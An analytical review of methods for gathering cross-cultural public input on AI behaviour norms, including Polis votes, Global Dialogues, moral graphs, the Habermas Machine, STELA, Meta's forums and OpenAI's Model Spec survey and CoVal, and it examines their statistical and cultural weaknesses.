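Nine of the 21 seed statements reappear in the public constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements, although Huang and colleagues thought their seeds were unlikely to have made much difference among 275 statements. The researchers had based five of those nine on Anthropic's constitution, including the ones on human rights, universal equality, and torture and slavery. The votes show that participants supported these principles, but they are weaker evidence that Americans would have raised human rights unprompted.

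Pilots without any seeds also had problems, as participants were often confused and proposed things that were out of scope. For a survey in several countries, a team from each country could write an equal share of the seeds, and the organisers could report how many of each team's statements survived.

Participants don't always agree with the statements organisers write. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, for which organisers had typically written 23 seed statements. A majority agreed with 70% of the opening seeds, compared with 84% of the statements from participants. This may be because organisers are more willing to include controversial ideas, or because participants try to write things others will like.

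Moderators have more power than seed writers because they can remove other people's ideas. In Gelauff's collection, they rejected almost half of participants' statements, although the rate was lower in a typical conversation. Rejected statements that already had at least ten votes had drawn more passes than usual, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests moderators mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones.

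A moderator can easily mistake an unfamiliar idea from another culture for an unclear one. Someone in Dakar might write "The AI should send a girl to her aunt before it talks to her about marriage". A moderator in California might remove this as irrelevant because a chatbot can't send anyone anywhere. A Senegalese moderator might recognise a norm about who should give such advice, and reword it as "When a girl asks about marriage, suggest that she also talk to an older relative". Each removal should need approval from someone who knows the culture the statement comes from.

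### Which statements people see

In Gelauff's collection, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Huang and colleagues report high agreement and suggest that public input on AI could "transcend partisan divides". Polis votes usually show high agreement because people submit short, agreeable sentences on most subjects, which may partly explain their result.

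The software adds to this effect. It chooses the next statement partly at random, but gives more weight to statements that people have agreed with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected, if the two are otherwise alike. After 30 votes the ratio is 961. This spares participants a lot of bad suggestions, but it also makes the result depend on who votes first. If a vote opens during daytime in America and the first ten voters reject a statement from Senegal, few people in Dakar may ever see it.

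A programming error switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so votes from that period may not be comparable with earlier ones. An organiser working across countries could switch the weighting off deliberately, at least until each statement has a minimum number of votes from each country.

### When clusters don't follow cultural lines

Group-informed consensus protects only the groups that Polis identifies, and Polis identifies at most five. Of the 114 conversations in Gelauff's collection with a recorded number of groups, 75% had two. The number depends partly on how the votes arrived, because Polis updates its clusters from their previous position rather than starting from scratch. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Changing the number of groups changes every statement's score, even if the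 votes stay the same.

A norm can score well even if most people from a small culture don't support it, when those people are part of a larger group. Suppose 1,000 people vote, 50 of them are Senegalese, and Polis finds two groups of 500, with all the Senegalese in group 1. A norm has the support of 90% of group 2 and 90% of the other 450 people in group 1, but only 10% of the Senegalese. Its support in group 1 is 82%, so its score is 0.82 × 0.90, or about 0.74, which would have passed the cut-off in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

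*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitutional process as a kind of majority rule. That is accurate for any minority too small to form its own cluster, but it isn't quite accurate when there are two large groups, because the scoring lets either one block a statement.

The obvious remedy is to calculate the score twice, once for the clusters and once for groups that the organisers name in advance, such as countries or religions. The Collective Intelligence Project used named groups in a project on political bias in AI with about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of its work in 2025, reports more than 70% agreement across these groups on what counts as bias.

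The clusters are still useful because the most important divisions may be within countries rather than between them. Secular people in Dakar and Ohio might vote alike and against their religious neighbours, which country averages would hide. A vote on AI regulation in Taiwan produced five opinion groups, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). Huang and colleagues chose not to break their votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. A cross-cultural project that did the same could not show whether cultures agree, so organisers need participants' consent to use at least their country and language.

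### Choosing a representative set of statements

Picking statements one at a time by score can produce a repetitive list, such as one with five versions of "be honest" at the top. Researchers in social choice, the mathematical study of voting, instead treat the statements as candidates for a committee and try to choose a set that, as a whole, represents the voters.

One standard for choosing a list of statements is justified representation. When n people choose k statements, it requires any group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same statement to include at least one person who agrees with a statement on the list.

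For example, suppose 100 people choose five statements about the Senegal prompt. Sixty approve five similar statements against moral comment. Another 20 approve only "Explain the Islamic background", and the last 20 approve only "Name the harms to wives". The five most popular statements all oppose moral comment, but justified representation requires including the other two statements because each is approved by n/k = 20 people.

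*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Fish and colleagues, extends this to statements that nobody has submitted. A language model reads participants' written opinions, writes new statements that a particular set of participants should like, and predicts how strongly each person would agree with a statement they haven't seen. The method then builds a list of statements that meets a stricter version of justified representation, measured against every statement that anyone could write. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) reports that the earlier project produced five statements to represent American opinion on how chatbots should adapt to individual users.

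The guarantee depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. Eriksson and colleagues found that newer models still underestimate how much societies differ, so an international project should ask people to vote on the finished list rather than rely on the predictions.

Such a list also differs from group-informed consensus in that it includes views common enough to deserve a place, even if they contradict each other. A developer can't train a single default on both "Name the harms to wives" and "Add no moral comment", but it could use the list to design several sets of defaults or to choose topics for discussion. A small group may still go unrepresented, because in a list of five statements, a view held by fewer than 20% of participants has no guaranteed place. Guaranteeing a place to each of 19 equally large countries would take at least 19 statements, and would work only if people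 within each country agreed on something.

### Global Dialogues

Votes across countries are still rare. Gelauff could determine the location of 82 of the 119 Polis conversations, and only five of these were global. The largest recent effort to consult people in many countries about AI is Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project launched in February 2025.

According to its *Global Dialogues* page, the Collective Intelligence Project recruits people through Prolific, as PRISM did, for online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on a system called Remesh. Some questions stay the same from round to round so that researchers can follow trends. AI companies, governments and charities can submit others. Participants answer some questions in their own words and can agree with other people's answers. Software translates between languages, which removes the English requirement that limited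 PRISM and OpenAI's survey, but the organisers and their partners still choose the topics.

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists seven rounds of the Global Dialogues, each with between 971 and 1,280 participants from roughly 55 to 65 countries, for a total of about 7,500. The Collective Intelligence Project's own figures differ. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives more than 6,000 people in seven rounds, while its review of 2025 gives over 10,000 in six.

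The Index also describes the participants as a representative sample of the globe. Hadfield, who works at the organisation, and Konya tested how closely they match the world's population. Their index runs from 0 to 1:

index = 1 − ½ × the sum, over all categories, of |share of sample − share of population|

Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender and 0.60 for country, which means that 40% of the sample would have to move to other countries to match the population. It scored only 0.34 for country, gender and age combined, though even an ideal sample of 1,000 would reach only about 0.79. Large traditional surveys that covered few countries scored below 0.22 on this combined measure, so Global Dialogues does comparatively well. Its sample still isn't representative of the world, and the index can't show whether people who join Prolific think differently from their neighbours.

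The organisation reports concern across cultures about fairness and misinformation, and strong support for transparency, explanations and ways to challenge an AI system's decisions. It also found regional and cultural differences, which it sees as a reason not to use one design for everyone. Only 28% of participants agreed that an AI system should override rules or authorities if it calculates that this would lead to a better outcome.

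One round dealt with AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that people prefer agents that ask permission before acting, even if this slows them down. Of those who use AI at work every day, 94% want a person to step in when it makes a mistake. "Ask before acting" is a norm in this report's sense, and is more specific than most of the 75 principles in the public constitution. It is a good candidate for a shared default, but the 94% figure covers daily users at work across the whole sample, and a developer would also need to know what people in each region want.

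Many of the other questions measure attitudes, which are harder to turn into rules. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that 36% of participants had at some point felt that an AI was conscious or truly understood them. People in Arabic-speaking regions firmly rejected the idea of AI consciousness, while those in southern Europe were more open to it. These answers suggest that people in the two regions would react differently to a chatbot that talked as if it had feelings, but they don't establish whether a chatbot should talk that way.

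A developer who saw only one published figure could also easily misjudge public trust. Agnew reports that 37% of people think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The review of 2025 gives 58% for a similar comparison with local elected representatives. The gap could come from the wording, the round or how the researchers counted answers.

A round with about 1,000 people from 60 countries has an average of 17 participants per country, which is too few to test for a majority in each one. Researchers can use the open dataset to compare larger regions or combine rounds that asked the same question. To establish that people in both Senegal and the United States accept a particular rule, the organisers would need to ask several hundred people in each country about it.

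## Finding agreement through discussion and stated reasons

Votes and rankings don't record why a woman in Dakar and a man in Ohio both want a chatbot to comment on morals only if asked, or whether either would change their mind after hearing from a co-wife. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that when reasons aren't recorded, two groups that disagree about free speech seem to have different tastes, although each has arguments the other could answer. Some projects therefore ask people for their reasons or let them revise their views.

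### From an interview to a values card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. The paper adapts Charles Taylor's definition of a value as a criterion that a person uses to make choices and cares about for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

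Each participant picks a prompt, and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks about a similar choice they faced, or about someone they admire, and what they or that person paid attention to. GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes. If someone else has already produced what looks like the same card, the software offers the participant that one.

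Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. The prompt came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and the participant answered that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked about the participant's own life, she described how scared she had been in college when she thought she was pregnant. The chatbot then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

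She accepted this for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. But the cards are meant to build a shared target for training models, and the card in the transcript doesn't mention her condition. If the card went into the results in that form, it recorded her as supporting a religious pluralism she had just rejected.

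### Judging which value is wiser

Participants next compare cards. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and decides whether the person in each became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters.

One prompt came from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. Some participants wanted ChatGPT to instil discipline, and others wanted it to spark curiosity. In GPT-4's story, the narrator realises that he wanted discipline for the sense of achievement it brings, and that curiosity can be a stronger way to achieve that feeling. Participants agreed that this realisation made him wiser. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because the two serve different goods.

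When a majority agrees about a pair, the software draws an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one and labels it with a context, such as "When advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows together are the moral graph. To find the winning cards, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages. In its usual form, the score of card v is

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of score(u)/arrows(u)

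Here N is the number of cards, d is usually 0.85, the sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, and arrows(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. Suppose participants judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B. After scaling the scores to add up to 100%, A gets 18%, B gets 34% and C gets 47%. B and C each won one comparison, but C ranks higher because it beat B, which had beaten A.

This saves many comparisons, but it assumes people would also find C wiser than A. If Senegalese participants had judged the first pair and Americans the second, C would rank first even though nobody in Senegal had considered it. An international version should draw an arrow only if most people in each country agree with it.

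### The American trial

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. They picked three divisive prompts: the ones about abortion and homework, and a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters of January 6, 2021. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

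Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair position. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about legitimacy.

These ratings are encouraging, but Klingefjord and colleagues read too much into one of them. They cite the 89% as evidence that people with lower-ranked cards endorsed the winning card over their own. The question they describe was about fairness, and a participant could think it fair that another card won and still prefer her own. Participants were also judging a graph, since the researchers had not yet trained a model on it.

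The trial produced some evidence that the method can bring out the views of people with relevant experience. Among participants who said they had considered an abortion or had one, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this card rose in the PageRank results, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This evidence covers only one card on one prompt, and GPT-4 wrote the stories that participants judged.

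Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how easily a convincing story can sway people. An organiser could find out by showing half the participants the reverse story, in which a parent starts with curiosity and learns the worth of discipline. If majorities approved of both stories, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's skill at writing them. The researchers also say they don't yet know how well the method works in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

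### The Habermas Machine

A moral graph combines separate judgements without requiring a group to agree on a text. The Habermas Machine, a system of language models, drafts a text for a group to endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

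About five people each write a private paragraph giving their opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election, under a rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Members then rank a few of the drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and criticisms, and members rank those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

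The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, who was a randomly chosen participant with some training and the chance to earn a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The comparison left out the criticism stage, and professional mediators might have done better.

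Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement within each group. Their index is the difference between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. It rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in a hundred joining the majority. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. Human mediators seemed to increase agreement similarly when the statements they wrote won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator rather than from the AI.

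Minorities gained more influence over the text than over people's opinions. On average they made up 29% of a group, and their views had 29% of the weight in the first statement. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. But when opinions shifted, they tended to shift towards the majority.

The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the UK population for a virtual citizens' assembly. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers also tested whether participants' views moved towards the side that the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant link.

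That check places each statement on a scale between the two sides of the question, so it can't detect a preference for certain concepts. A statement about polygyny could sit in the middle and still describe marriage purely as a matter of individual choice. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think their results depend on anything distinctive about the UK, but they have not tested the system elsewhere.

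*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system whose election rule could weigh everyone's approval equally or consider only the most dissenting member's. The second option would suit a search for norms that every culture can accept. But it rewards people who exaggerate their objections and, like slider scores, it has problems when people use scales differently. The later system uses rankings instead.

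### What communities asked for in STELA

Participants in *STELA* talked to each other directly, in focus groups of women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. Each group discussed short chatbot conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. Bergman and colleagues drew 38 rules from these discussions and compared them with published rules for the chatbots Claude (Anthropic), Sparrow (DeepMind) and Llama 2 (Meta). The table shows how much of each set of rules dealt with five of the ten topics the researchers used.

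| Topic | Communities | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

These participants from marginalised groups wanted chatbots to be polite, but several said politeness should never come before truth, whereas a developer might expect them to care most about protection from offence. They asked for sources, context, and a chatbot that admits what it doesn't know. In one case, a chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in tech to unequal access to computers. One participant called this "partly correct" and pointed out that states provide worse services to Black schools, an omission that a score for appropriateness would not have revealed.

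Bergman and colleagues think the differences reflect developers' own perspectives and organisational needs. The examples probably contributed too, because the researchers had selected conversations in which a chatbot might be subtly disrespectful to the participants' group, which gave participants little reason to bring up weapons or the right to health care. Their silence on human rights doesn't mean they would have rejected rules about them.

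Some rules came up in all four communities, such as giving accurate information and avoiding stereotypes. Others came from only one community. Latino participants, for example, objected to the term "illegal aliens". The researchers did not ask anyone to reach a consensus, and the communities met separately. The shared rules therefore show that different groups raised similar concerns, but not whether they would accept each other's wording.

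### Meta's Community Forums

Neither STELA nor the Habermas Machine gave participants much information about the subject. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists this as a limit of the Habermas Machine, which looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Meta's Community Forums, run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, try to inform people first. They use Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample answers a survey, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and answers the survey again.

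At the first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, participants discussed questions such as which human traits chatbots should not have and whether chatbots should risk offence to be original. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108 who did not deliberate. According to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a net change of about 18 people. This result measures attitudes to AI in general rather than agreement on a norm for chatbots.

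Later forums moved on to AI agents and AI wearables, and included more countries outside Europe and the Americas (Meta; Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | Chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | AI agents |
| 2025 | US | 319 | AI wearables |
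| November 2025 | India, US | 503 | AI agents |

The Stanford researchers describe the 2023 forum as four independent deliberations, so Germans did not have to persuade Brazilians or even listen to them. This design can show whether informed people in different countries reach similar conclusions on their own, which would be good evidence of a shared norm. It doesn't test whether people would change their minds after hearing reasons from another country.

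Framing affects these forums just as it affects surveys. One question in 2024 was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" Someone in Lagos who thinks an agent should wait until she asks for help would have to object to the question itself. The choice of experts matters too. A panel on polygyny made up of an economist and a women's rights lawyer would inform people differently from one that also included an imam and a co-wife.

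### Risks when the discussion crosses cultures

Moral Graph Elicitation, the Habermas Machine and STELA have each been tested in only one country, and the 2023 forum kept participants from different countries apart. They provide little evidence of what happens when people from different cultures have to agree on one text, but their designs suggest where that process could go wrong.

A video call about the Senegal prompt might include a village elder, his daughter-in-law, a teacher from Dakar and two Americans. The daughter-in-law may agree with whatever the elder says, and the organisers would count this as two people reaching the same view. STELA's participants identified themselves by two letters, but they could see each other. The Habermas Machine offers more protection because its members write in private and never learn who holds which opinion. That protection fails if the family shares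 one phone and the elder reads what she has written.

Private writing also favours people who write well in the working language. STELA required fluent English, and the Habermas Machine asked for up to 200 words on each question. The Americans on the call could give three reasons and an example, while the teacher might simplify her view to fit her English. Translation would let everyone write in their best language, but participants would also need to read the group statement in that language and confirm that it still contains their reasons.

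People also differ in how openly they disagree. The Habermas Machine gave minority views extra weight only after members had criticised the first statement. Someone who considers it rude to find fault with a text prepared for the group may write that it is very good, and the system then has nothing to correct. The final statement would favour participants from cultures where people complain most freely. Organisers could ask participants what other people in their town might dislike about the statement, which lets them raise an objection without presenting it as their own.

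The mediating model has its own biases. Chatbots' English answers lean towards secular and self-expression values, so a model's drafts may lean the same way. The Habermas Machine's second model, which predicts how participants will rank the drafts, learned from rankings by people in the UK. If it misjudges what the elder would like, it may discard the draft he would have ranked first before he sees it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the researcher Palomo Hernández, who argues that a system's training data, its target and its method of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Running the same discussion with two different models would show how much the outcome depends on the mediator.

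An interviewing model can also impose a view of what counts as a reason. Klingefjord and colleagues look for values in the meaningful choices a person has made. A co-wife whose father arranged her marriage may have few such choices to describe, though she may have clear views on what a husband owes his wives. The question about someone she admires would probably work better. A believer who says "God forbids it" has already given his reason, and further questions about what he pays attention to may replace it with one that is easier to put on a card.

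### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

An overlapping consensus requires agreement on a rule but not on the reasons for it, yet both AI methods tend to mix the rule with the reasons. GPT-4's stories start from something that both values are "really about", so an arrow in the moral graph depends on people accepting a common purpose. The opinions given to the Habermas Machine usually include a justification, and a group statement may include reasons for its position.

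Suppose participants are ranking statements, and one reads, "A chatbot should leave out moral comment on polygyny, because each person must judge such things for herself." A secular liberal would approve. A devout Muslim who wants the same rule, because he considers polygyny a lawful form of marriage, might rank the statement last. The organisers would then report a disagreement about a rule that both people accept. They could avoid this by asking people to vote on the rule alone and listing the reasons separately.

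Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because they see it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". High endorsement of such a statement doesn't show that anyone has accepted a rule. Participants should therefore be asked separately whether the statement describes the group's views fairly and whether they accept the rule for a chatbot.

Reasons are still worth collecting because they help predict where an agreement will break down. For example, the doctor and the sons in the hospital accepted the same answer for reasons that pointed to their later disagreement. Organisers can use people's reasons to write further cases for them to vote on. For the rule about moral comment, they might add a prompt asking for the advantages of living together before marriage. The secular liberal would probably still want no moral comment, while the devout Muslim might now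 want some.

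## Turning raters' judgements into written rules for a model

Even if a secular liberal and a devout Muslim vote for the same rule on moral comment, a developer has to decide whether judgements about a few prompts justify changing a document that applies to hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI, for example, compared people's rankings from its August 2025 survey with its Model Spec, drafted new wording where the two differed, and adopted some of the changes.

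### What the participants ranked

OpenAI showed each of the roughly 1,000 participants between 5 and 20 prompts from imaginary users, with four candidate answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. It didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. Participants had to be able to read English, but could give their explanations in their native language. Those outside the United States lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, Kenya, India and Japan.

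According to Hitzig and colleagues, the researchers generated prompts to cover 12 principles from the February 2025 Model Spec that people could plausibly see differently, such as "Uphold fairness" and "Be empathetic". The answers were an ordinary one from GPT-4o and others that a model wrote from different points of view. This should have offered more variety than repeated runs of one model, though a model still decided which points of view to include.

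### The Model Spec Ranker

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI needed to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its staff knew what the text was supposed to mean, but drafting and testing new rules required hundreds of thousands of rankings. The researchers therefore built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) that reads the Model Spec and ranks the four answers to each prompt.

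When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The ranker has to interpret vague sentences, such as OpenAI's example, "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." For the Senegal prompt, one reader would give the top rank to an answer that only makes the economic case for polygyny, while another would prefer one that also gives critics' views. GPT-5 Thinking, the ranker, also decided which conversations were relevant to each section of the Model Spec, so the results for each section depend on its judgement of relevance as well as its rankings.

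### What 80% agreement can mean

The 80% figure measures how often two rankings of the same four answers matched, not the share of people who endorse the Model Spec. It depends heavily on which answers are ranked. Suppose one of the four is so poor that everybody puts it last. Four answers make six pairs, and the poor one is in three of them. If participants and the ranker agree on all three of those pairs but on only 60% of the others, they agree on 80% overall, even though they match only slightly more often than chance on the answers that divide people.

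A project that draws its prompts from a developer's existing principles can't reveal much about subjects those principles leave out, such as what a chatbot should tell a man about his duties to his mother. The mix of prompts also affects the average, which would have been lower with more prompts about politics and sex and higher with more about expressing uncertainty.

A pooled figure can also hide differences between countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, so if they agreed with the ranker 90% of the time and everyone else agreed 75% of the time, the total would still be 80%. With fewer than 40 people in a typical country, OpenAI couldn't have estimated agreement precisely for most countries, but it could have compared larger regions.

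The most serious doubt is that the ranker, GPT-5 Thinking, might match people because it has learned to predict their preferences, regardless of what the Model Spec contains. OpenAI had trained it partly on data about what people prefer, and acknowledges that this probably affects how it interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI could test this by running the ranker again without the Model Spec, or with another developer's document. If agreement stayed at 78%, the Model Spec would be contributing almost nothing to the result.

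Models also make mistakes when they apply such documents. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote answers and then judged them against OpenAI's specification. It scored 79% on average and did worse on rules such as avoiding political manipulation. Politics was also one of the areas where participants and the ranker disagreed. Part of that disagreement could come from the ranker misapplying the rule rather than from the public rejecting it, although GPT-4.1 is an older model than the ranker.

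The 80% figure is evidence that, on prompts and answers OpenAI chose, this group of people and GPT-5 Thinking usually had the same preferences. Their disagreements are more useful than the overall figure because they point to particular rules that people can read and discuss.

### Two routes from rankings to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest gaps between the participants' rankings and the ranker's into proposed changes to the Model Spec, one automated and one led by researchers. Suppose most participants rank first an answer about polygyny that sticks to economics, while the ranker prefers one that also covers the harms to wives. In the automated method, a reasoning model reads the rankings and the participants' reasons, then proposes a new sentence for the Model Spec, such as "Add no moral comment unless the user asks for it." The ranker ranks the answers again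 with that sentence added, and the system keeps the proposal if it brings the ranker closer to the participants.

The researchers ran this both on large batches of conversations, to find broad patterns, and on one conversation at a time, so the model could consider finer points. The two versions produced many of the same proposals. But a proposed sentence can improve agreement on the prompts it came from without improving it on others, so a developer should test proposals on prompts it has held back. The results also depend on which model ranks the answers. A sentence that changes GPT-5 Thinking's rankings might have no effect on another model's, and human readers might understand it differently from either model.

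In the researcher-led method, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether people's written reasons supported the intention behind each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. For one conversation, the researcher concluded that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs that a user was suicidal, which the automated method missed.

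Reading responses by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows, and the results depend on what the researcher notices. A researcher who understands a veiled remark about suicide may still miss what a Senegalese participant means by wanting a girl to speak to her aunt. Researchers from several countries could each draft rule changes from the same responses, and OpenAI could compare their drafts.

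Both methods have to turn comments about one prompt into a rule for many. OpenAI concedes that this "is not an exact science" and that the only way to be sure would be to ask people about the proposed rule and its effects on the model, which it did not do. It had come closer in earlier pilot studies, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as the model's behaviour. OpenAI also brought back 685 of the survey's participants for a later test of *CoVal*, but had them rank more answers. It could have shown them the proposed rules at the same time.

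### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing participants' preferences alongside safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably work out a user's intent. They distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something the Model Spec already intended but expressed poorly, from changes of principle, where participants wanted something it opposed. OpenAI warned that the higher a rule's level of authority, the less likely it was to adopt a change to that rule.

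One adopted change concerned political writing. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", with the same exception, and adds that this applies to any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign. A user could therefore ask for a speech supporting a named candidate, provided it was for the general public.

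OpenAI turned down two other proposals, at least for now. Many participants wanted the model to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because this risked targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI had already said it intended to allow but postponed to do more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and points out that the company, not the public it surveyed, makes the final decision.

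OpenAI had a good reason for refusing tailored political content. A participant who sees one letter to young voters can judge whether that letter is acceptable, but not what happens when a campaign sends a million different letters. OpenAI also had to consider its own *Political campaigning restrictions*, which bar customers from producing individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked again. Because it didn't, it doesn't know whether hearing its main objection would have changed their minds.

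The review also makes the process hard to judge from outside. OpenAI clarifies its rules when participants want what it already intends, but weighs differing views against risks that only its staff have seen. A developer could better show that the public has real influence by naming a rule it had opposed and then adopted because people in several countries asked for it.

### Traces in the later Model Spec

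OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Model Spec. The October 2025 version contains a passage that closely fits one of the survey's findings. In April, OpenAI (2025) told the model not to encourage self-harm and to tell users that help was available, but the section on self-harm didn't mention indirect hints. By October, OpenAI had added that the model should respond just as supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. One new example is a user who has lost his job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope.

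This is what the researcher had inferred from the participants' responses. But the passage doesn't mention the survey, and the rule has the highest level of authority, where OpenAI said public proposals were least likely to succeed. In March 2026, OpenAI said updates usually come from public feedback, problems found during testing, new safety policies and new products, and any of these could have led to the passage.

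The October version also has an example about criticising pseudoscience, another area where participants and the ranker had disagreed. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The model should write it, and the sample answer adds that the criticism is aimed at the practice and not at any religion. Again, nothing in the text connects this example with the survey. If OpenAI recorded the source of each change and its level of support in each region, outsiders could see which rules came from the public.

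### CoVal and the weight of a criterion

*CoVal*, released in January 2026, contains criteria that the survey's participants wrote themselves or rated from −10 to +10. Before publishing it, Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove entries that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or roughly 15 per prompt.

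The full version keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict. To score a new answer against them, Hitzig and colleagues give each criterion a weight:

weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

They add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the highest total any answer could reach. A criterion with a negative mean lowers the score of an answer that does what it describes. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the effect shrinks as the number grows. These invented cases show how it works:

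| Criterion | Ratings | Mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 people all give 6 | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| B | Its author alone gives 10 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| C | 12 people give 10 and 4 give −6 | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| D | 16 people all give 4 | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Criterion A has 16 supporters and B has only one, yet A doesn't beat B by much. B even beats D, which 16 people support mildly. This ranking protects unusual ideas that nobody else had the chance to rate, but it also rewards people who give their own suggestions a 10.

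The comparison between A and C matters more for finding shared norms. Everyone accepts A, while a quarter of the raters object to C, yet both get a weight of 12. If those four people were the only participants from Africa, the score would not show that everyone from that region objected. Group-informed consensus, the score used in Polis, would put A well ahead of C. *CoVal* released the raw ratings so that others could try different scoring rules, and one that scores each region separately seems the most important to try.

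### What the short version leaves out

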